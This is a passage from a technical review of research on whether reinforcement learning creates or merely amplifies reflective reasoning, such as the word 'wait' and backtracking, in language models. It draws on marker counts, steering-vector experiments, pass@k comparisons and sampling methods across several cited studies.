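Here $e$ is the share of answers that openly acknowledge an error, $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is the accuracy with the longer cue, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy without a cue, counting only answers that don't mention an error. If a checkpoint acknowledges an error in 40% of its answers and the two accuracies are 50% and 10%, the formula gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26%. When "Wait," led the model to acknowledge an error, it did about as well as if someone had told it about the error, and otherwise the cue made almost no difference.

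Without help, the models generally assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer that followed from a corrupted solution than to the right answer. The gap shrank during pretraining and came close to zero in some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed.

### How often a base model reflects without help

In those experiments the researchers wrote the "Wait,". Zhu and colleagues measured how often a base model starts reflecting by itself, using Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500. They found reflection in about 0.6% of its answers, or three in 500. Their list of markers included "wait" and "try again", which Liu and colleagues had rejected as unreliable, so the true rate could be lower still. (It could also be higher if the model sometimes reconsidered a step without using any of the listed words.)

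DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflects in almost every answer. The researchers then cut its solutions off just before the first reflection marker, put the text in the base model's prompt, and let the base model continue. It now reflected 18.6% of the time.

They conclude that pretraining had left a hidden capacity for reflection. The two models' internal activations partly support this. In both models, the activations just before a reflection formed a separate cluster from those at similar points where no reflection followed.

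The base model may only have been continuing the style of its prompts, which were written as someone thinking aloud and stopped where another model had been about to write "wait". The 18.6% is evidence that the base model can predict where such a word belongs, but not that it had detected an error. The contrast with the distilled model also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because that model learned to reflect from supervised examples.

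How often base models reflect and backtrack clearly depends on the model and the prompt, as the contrast that Gandhi and colleagues found between Qwen and Llama also suggests. These rates are hard to compare, though, because each research group counts differently.

### Do reflective answers score higher?

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers are more accurate when it reflects, as they should be if reflection were the source of its gains. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

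This comparison holds the question constant, which removes the most obvious bias, but another remains because a model has more reason to reconsider when an attempt is going badly. Reflective answers could therefore start at a disadvantage, so reflection may have corrected some of them even if they are right no more often than the others. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may help during training by making the model try more approaches, which a test of the finished model can't detect.

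*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (May 2025) reports a similar comparison for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that takes images as well as text, and two models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, VLAA-Thinker and MM-EUREKA. The researchers sampled 16 answers from each model to every question in MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, and searched the answers for words such as "re-evaluate".

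| Model | Answers with reflective words | Accuracy of those answers | Overall MathVision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.07% | 20.17% | 24.87% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59% | 18.98% | 26.61% |
| MM-EUREKA | 11.98% | 18.68% | 28.36% |

In all three models, reflective answers were less accurate than average. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the frequency of reflective answers in MM-EUREKA, but their accuracy fell slightly while the model as a whole improved. If the overall scores come from comparable sampling, the accuracy of answers without reflective words rose from about 25% to about 30%, which accounts for most of the gain. The researchers call the aha moment "more of a mirage" than a sign of reasoning ability.

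That claim is slightly stronger than the numbers support. The model may reflect more on harder problems, which would lower the accuracy of reflective answers even if reflecting helped. Also, the starting model is "base" only in that it precedes this round of GRPO, so the 6.07% may not come from pretraining alone.

Counting words can also mislead by picking up noise. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, then compared the rewards of answers with and without particular words. Answers containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" received higher rewards, while answers containing "recheck" or the unhyphenated "reevaluate" received lower ones. A hyphen can't change the quality of the reasoning, and "reevaluate" almost never occurred, so some of these differences must be noise.

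The best evidence that reflection helps comes from changing it directly. Zhu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations just before reflections, subtracted the average from similar points without reflection, and called the difference $v$. While the model was answering, they altered the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v \rangle$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far $h$ already points in the reflective direction. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens that component, and a negative one weakens it. In a comparison experiment, adding "wait" to the end of short answers forced the models to continue.

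| Model | MATH-500, unchanged | With "wait" added | With reflection strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

A gain of 12 points with no training is large, and adding the word by itself did far less. However, the low starting score is a problem here too. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500 before training, higher than the 56.8% it reached with the intervention. Strengthening the direction also doubled the length of the model's answers, so it may have kept the model from stopping too early, or fixed some other fault that a better prompt would also fix. In the distilled model, weakening reflection shortened the answers by about a third and lowered its score by only 1.5 points.

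### Gradual growth during training

None of this rules out a large change during reinforcement learning, and two projects that tracked reflection during training saw it increase. Xie and colleagues found that "check", "verify" and similar words became steadily more common over the first 1,800 steps of their run, and that some self-reflection was already visible at step 10. They conclude that there was probably no distinct aha moment. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and average answer length grew from 500 tokens to about 2,000 within 1,000 steps. Their main run started from an instruction-tuned model, though, so the early reflection may come from instruction tuning.

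Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with *SRPO*, a variant of GRPO that begins with mathematics and adds programming later. They saw little checking or reflection early on, then a gradual increase in reflection, correction and backtracking. This conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' finding that the same base model already had these habits and changed little. The two groups may disagree because they measured the habits differently. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the answers, while Zhang and colleagues counted any answer containing a word from a list that included "but" and "maybe".

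Word counts of this kind also rise when answers get longer, even if the model reflects at the same rate. If every 100 tokens had a 5% chance of containing one of the listed words, a 500-token answer would contain at least one about 23% of the time, and a 2,000-token answer about 64%. R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as its base model's (4,965 characters against 621), so an increase per answer could be much smaller per line of text.

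The algorithm can contribute to the extra length. Many versions of GRPO divide each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so long wrong answers lose less probability per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, each token of a wrong 500-token answer receives a push of about −0.0012, but each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer receives only about −0.0003. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the two divisions, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy held up. An increase in length is therefore poor evidence that a model is reflecting more.

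Still, the increase is more than an artefact. Zeng and colleagues measured the jump in verification and backtracking in Mistral Small 24B using GPT-4o's labels, which do not depend on a list of words. On hard problems, the behaviour was almost absent from the base model's answers but appeared in about half of the trained model's.

Even at a rate of 0.6%, reinforcement learning would sample some reflective answers. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one contains reflection is about 9% ($1 - 0.994^{16}$). With 64 questions, about six groups in each step would include a reflective answer. Whether training then makes reflection more common depends on whether those answers earn the reward more often than the others in their groups.

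## What does reinforcement learning do to reflection that is already there?

Kou and colleagues tracked one reflection marker, the word "wait", through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 released or finished models, counted every spelling of the word, and divided by the number of tokens. They treat a rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens as near-absence. A typical reasoning model writes the word three to five times per 1,000 tokens.

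### Large gains without the word

Eighteen of the models came from zero-RL on base models that lacked "wait". The nine base models belong to the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed near-absent. The descendants of Qwen2.5-32B show the contrast with other kinds of training:

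| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Zero-RL | 91.4% | below 0.01 |
| DAPO | Zero-RL | 76.4% | below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and still scored slightly higher than the two models that used it constantly. Low starting scores probably inflate the median gain of 42.9 points, but the final scores don't depend on them.

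The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, mostly to open real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, since Alibaba added reasoning and synthetic data late in Qwen3's pretraining. If so, training could have reinforced it, since a batch of 1,000 answers of 430 tokens each would contain the word about once. But the same recipe left Qwen3-14B at 0.04 per 1,000, and their own GRPO run on Qwen3-4B raised the rate only from 0.02 to 0.03, so training doesn't reliably make a rare word more common.

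The count of 18 excludes released runs that reached less than half their published score or had too many unfinished answers. Kou and colleagues added this rule after the first non-Qwen models scored far below their published accuracy. Rules added partway through a study deserve some suspicion, but this one made little difference, since reflection stayed near-absent in 22 of 23 runs without it.

A bigger gap is that none of the 18 runs started from Llama or from a model anywhere near the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already written "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero may well have been an increase in a word the base model already used. *Ring-Zero* is a possible counterexample at a still larger scale, since it reports that self-verification emerged during zero-RL on a trillion-parameter model. But Kou and colleagues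 point out that no one measured how often the base model used the marker. The developers also designed the first training stage to amplify reasoning tokens that the base model gave very low probabilities, which implies that they expected to find some.

### How the word gets into a model

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces led 13 of 14 models whose base lacked "wait" to use the word, at a median rate of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens. The fourteenth, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used it 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, apparently because it had learned different verbal habits from its teacher.

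OLMo 3 7B began using "wait" often before any fine-tuning. The word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Its meaning changed too. Ten annotators examined 27 occurrences from each stage and judged two of the pretraining ones to be reflective, compared with 15 of the mid-training ones.

The developers had deliberately put reasoning into that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report, describes adding "thinking traces" to lay the foundation for both the Think and RL-Zero models. One new dataset targets seven abilities, among them self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking, and the choice drew partly on Gandhi and colleagues' work. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the traces. (Some of these tasks use "backtracking" in a different sense, such as working from an answer back to the original problem.)

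The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by training OLMo 3 without those traces and counting how often it writes "wait". A related experiment in *Olmo 3* makes the explanation more plausible. When the mid-training data included the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, the resulting models wrote those tokens in their answers, and the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49.4% to zero because the checker could no longer read the answers. Replacing the tokens with ordinary text largely avoided the problem. So a modest amount of mid-training data can make a base model write a particular string.

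Newer base models tend to write "wait" before any reinforcement learning. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested did so, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96. A high rate of "wait" after reinforcement learning is therefore no evidence that the training taught such models to use the word.

### Two recipes, one base model

When the Allen Institute applied zero-RL directly to the OLMo 3 base, the rate of "wait" rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, then ended at about 12.7. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, whose base model already used the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under zero-RL. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changed the rate much less in OLMo 3 Think, from 3.9 to 4.5 at 7B and from 4.5 to 4.2 at 32B.

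Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo 3 base for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe. The table gives the rate of "wait" at step 400 as a multiple of the base model's rate.

| Training run | All answers | Finished answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's RL-Zero | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Own GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Own GRPO, small KL penalty | 0.97 | 1.13 |

The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation for the difference. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes OLMo 3's reinforcement learning as a variation of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the version of the new recipe in which "wait" became rarer also had no penalty. Kou and colleagues leave the cause open.

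GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so "wait" becomes more likely when the answers that contain it score better than the others in their group. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a hard question contain the word, and 6 of those 8 are correct but only 2 of the others. Correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so the advantages of the answers with "wait" add up to 6 − 2 = +4. On an easy question, all 8 answers without the word might be correct, while 4 of the 8 with it hit the length limit and are marked wrong. Correct answers then get +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73, and the sum for the answers with "wait" is 4 × 0.58 − 4 × 1.73 ≈ −4.6. Two recipes with different questions or length limits could therefore have opposite effects on how often a model writes "wait".

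In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't occur once in 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Kou and colleagues conclude that the training penalised the word "wait" itself. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had been reaching the limit of 3,072 tokens and receiving no reward, so the model could have dropped the word simply because it learned to write shorter answers. But "wait" disappeared almost as completely with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

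That experiment is better evidence about the word "Wait," than about reflection. A control used the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,", and "Next," fell to 12% of its earlier rate, so "Wait," was probably a verbal tic that did nothing for the reasoning. When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions that actually checked and backtracked, reinforcement learning made both habits more common.

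### Does "wait" still signal an error?

A word that becomes two and a half times as common may be losing its meaning. Kou and colleagues registered this prediction before the main run. To test it, they took the opening steps of a solution and made a second copy containing one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both copies and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. They counted a marker after the flawed copy as a hit and one after the correct copy as a false alarm.

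Two numbers from signal detection theory summarise the results:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the marker separates flawed steps from correct ones better. A lower $c$ means that the model writes it more readily in both cases. For "wait" alone in OLMo 3 RL-Zero:

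| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After training, $z(0.737) \approx 0.63$ and $z(0.254) \approx -0.66$, which gives $d' \approx 1.29$ and $c \approx 0.01$. The prediction failed. "Wait" became a better signal of errors, although the model also wrote it more often after correct steps.

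Even so, "wait" does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. If one step in twenty contained an error, only about 11% of the base model's alarms would follow a real error ($0.05 \times 0.471$ divided by $0.05 \times 0.471 + 0.95 \times 0.199$). After training, the figure would be about 13%. Training has a larger effect on how many errors the model reacts to.

The test covers only planted arithmetic errors and follows a single training run. A hit means that the model wrote a revision marker, not that it found or fixed the mistake. In the OLMo 3 Think models, sensitivity for all revision markers together barely changed, going from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7B and from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32B.

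Some of the extra "waits" in RL-Zero have little to do with errors. On one problem that the model solved at every stage, it wrote "wait" 10 times before training and 36 times after, in answers of similar length. The base model used it in questions such as "Wait, is that correct?", but the trained model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common.

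The rate also depends heavily on how researchers sample. At a temperature of 0.6, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its answers ran into the length limit. It probably got stuck repeating the word in many of those answers. The word was also more common on grade-school problems (17.1 per 1,000 tokens) than on the far harder AIME 2024 (7.4), though one would expect the reverse if its frequency tracked difficulty.

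### Words and revisions

Counting how often a model writes "wait" can miss revision entirely. Zeng and colleagues saw verification and backtracking rise sharply in Mistral Small 24B on olympiad-level problems, but when Kou and colleagues tested the same trained model on MATH-500, they found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. Only a few of those were real uses, all of them "But wait!" after the final answer. The two groups used different problems, but the simplest explanation is that the model learned to check its work using other words.

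Kou and colleagues looked for other openers, including "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". None replaced "wait" in their GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math, where "however" made up at least 99.6% of the listed sentence openers they found. Their search would miss revisions that use none of the listed phrases.

Using another model to judge whether a sentence revises anything is not a safe substitute. Human annotators and two judge models labelled the same 60 sentences, some from the OLMo 3 base and some from late in RL-Zero:

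| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B's labels showed a fall where the annotators' labels showed a rise. The sample is only sixty sentences, and the 95% interval around the annotators' second figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Still, the human labels suggest that revision itself became more common under RL-Zero, along with the word. Gandhi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues used different judges, so this doesn't overturn their results, but their behaviour counts need a similar check.

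Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after a correct step and used Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether the model then revised that step. The OLMo 3 base did so 11.7% of the time, against 5.0% after "Next,". After RL-Zero, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. The largest effect was in the Qwen2.5-32B base, which almost never writes "wait" itself but revised 36.2 percentage points more often after it than after "Next,". These figures are unreliable because, on a sample of the continuations, the judge caught only 26.8% of the revisions that annotators saw. A second measure, which looked for changed values, failed its own check. The results are weak evidence that a base model can respond to a cue it doesn't produce, and research on models' internal activations has tested that idea more directly.

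### A signal that the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. The second model is the first one fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Their approach builds on *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which identified behaviours in distilled models, such as backtracking and example testing, as targets for steering.

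The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these solutions and recorded their activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they averaged the activations from shortly before the backtracking and subtracted the average over all sentences to get a steering vector. The best place to measure was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. Adding the vector to a model's activations while it writes shows what effect the vector has.

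The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to act on a signal that pretraining had already created.

The vector does more than promote one word, because it does not significantly boost "wait" or "but" when projected onto the model's vocabulary. Adding the overall mean activation or the vector for a different reasoning step had much less effect than adding this vector. But random noise also raised the share of "wait" somewhat, so part of the distilled model's backtracking may be a general reaction to disturbance.

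The similarity of the two vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and the two models read identical text, so we should expect them to represent it in similar ways. The failure to steer the base model is more informative, but Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered a step in other words would have scored zero. They also found the direction active in many places where no backtracking followed, and they describe the result as an existence proof from one pair of models. It is still unknown what the direction represents, though it may be something like doubt.

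### Steering a base model at the right moments

Ward and colleagues studied only a distilled model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares distilled models with models trained by reinforcement learning. Four of its nine trained models are zero-RL models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, all with Qwen2.5 bases. Four others are DeepSeek-R1 distillations, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

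They first sorted each trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using a small network (a sparse autoencoder) that finds recurring patterns in activations. For each kind, they then trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that step. Finally they combined the two models. The base model writes the answer, and the trained model follows along. Wherever they disagree about the next token, the trained model's activations determine which vector to apply. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

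$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{trained model} - \text{base}}$$

These are the MATH-500 results:

| Base model | Training of the other model | Base | Steered base | Trained model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
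| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both (QwQ) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over MATH-500 and two other mathematics tests, recovery averaged 76% for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but their results produce that average only if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues interpret these results to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

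The best comparison is between the three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which have similar final scores. Steering closed 60% of the gap for the one trained only by reinforcement learning and about 15% for the other two. The average of 76% is higher than the results for large models. On MATH-500, steering left 14 points of the 32B model's gain unexplained.

The method steered only 5 to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't supply the answers. In control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B models, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

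But the trained model still determines where to intervene and which vector to use, and the researchers fitted the vectors to its next tokens. What it learned about mathematics in training could affect the result through those choices, so a recovery of 60% doesn't mean that the base model could have solved the problems with a little encouragement.

Low recovery for the distilled models is also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their vectors may be bad at reproducing what distillation changes. Kou and colleagues' counts make this a serious possibility. The distilled 32B model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens and its base almost never does, so the vectors had to induce an unfamiliar way of writing as well as better reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, like the base model, almost never writes "wait", and steering the base towards that model was much easier.

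## Does reinforcement learning only amplify what pretraining left?

By steering a few of a base model's tokens, Venhoff and colleagues recovered much of what reinforcement learning had added. Results like theirs have led many researchers to say that reinforcement learning only amplifies what pretraining left in a model. That claim is hard to pin down, because training could do any of three things:

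- It could make good answers more frequent. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts might come to solve it in 80%.
- It could make a rare skill usable. The success rate might rise from one attempt in 10,000 to one in two.
- It could create a skill that the base model lacks.

People who say reinforcement learning "only amplifies" deny that it creates skills, but the line between a very rare skill and a missing one is partly a matter of definition. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, including correct solutions to problems it has never solved. In practice, a model counts as lacking a skill if the skill doesn't appear within a stated number of attempts, and much of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow.

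### Counting attempts

The usual test is pass@k, under which one correct answer in $k$ attempts is enough. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time solves it at least once in 64 attempts with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. For rarer successes, the verdict depends on the budget:

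| Success rate per attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 64% | about 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 1% | 8% |

If training only makes existing answers more frequent, the trained model should lead at $k = 1$ and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. If training creates new skills, the trained model should keep its lead.

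The base model can even overtake the trained model when both get many attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 50% for the trained model and 96% for the base model.

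### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* in April 2025. On mathematics problems, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained. They gave each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. They found a similar pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

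On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) later found the same crossing in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

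The pattern is less uniform than Yue and colleagues' summary implies. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| Model | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
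| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500, even with 256 attempts. So did the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms, and three of the six trained models matched or beat the base model on Omni-MATH. The differences are about a point, so the trained and base models were roughly tied at this stage, and the trained model fell behind as training continued.

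Overfitting may explain part of that loss. At 128 problems per step, the model sees each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which matter most at large $k$. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, respectively.

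One of the solutions they print as sound contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and candy hearts. The base model gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, and tries again. On its last try it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it gets the correct answer, 73. The method is right, so this is more than a guess, but counting the solution as sound shows how generous the criterion can be.

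Programming is a better check because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck. The base models caught up there too. Yue and colleagues also show that the test can detect expansion, since a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces stayed well above the base model at every $k$.

They have less evidence for their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. They sampled 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers.

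### Getting the gain without training

If training mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a better way of sampling should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers $x$ in proportion to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

where $p$ is the base model's own probability. Raising $p$ to a power makes likely answers much likelier relative to the rest. Lowering the temperature looks similar but sharpens each token separately. Suppose one solution has probability 0.4 and three others, which share a different first word, have 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, sharpening whole answers gives the best solution $0.16/(0.16 + 3 \times 0.04)$, or 57%. Sharpening the first word alone gives its opening only $0.16/(0.16 + 0.36)$, or 31%, because the three weaker solutions pool their probability.

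There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then the program picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. Whether the new version replaces the old one depends on their relative probabilities. After ten rounds, the model moves on to the next block. The method uses no checker or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

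| Model, MATH-500 | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Sharpening recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain on the two Qwen models, and lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%. Much of GRPO's gain on these models was therefore available without changing the weights. The Phi comparison is not very informative, because the GRPO run barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

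MATH-500 is a favourable test for sharpening because Qwen models can recite many of its problems, and models give memorised solutions high probability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about the same with sharpening (38.9%) as with GRPO (39.9%), although the GRPO training used only mathematics.

Karan and Du's sharpened sampling also still produced varied answers. Its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every $k$ above 1 and eventually matched the base model's. Concentrating on likely answers is apparently not enough to cause the narrower range seen in trained models.

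### Problems gained and problems lost

An average score can hide that a model has started solving some problems and stopped solving others. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted questions by which model solved them at least once. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who wrote *Mirage or Method?*) They drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question for most of the math and at least 1,024 for other subjects, but only 256 for OLMo 2.

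| Trained model | Both solve it | Gained | Lost | Neither solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B, all subjects | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B, all subjects | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mathematics | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The imbalance is large for ProRL and Skywork, but 16 gained against 23 lost could easily be chance. Some turnover would appear even if the model had not changed. If a model solves a question once in 5,000 attempts on average, it has about a 56% chance of solving it at least once in a batch of 4,096, so two batches from the same model would disagree about that question about half the time. Comparing two batches from the same model would have shown how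 much of the turnover is noise.

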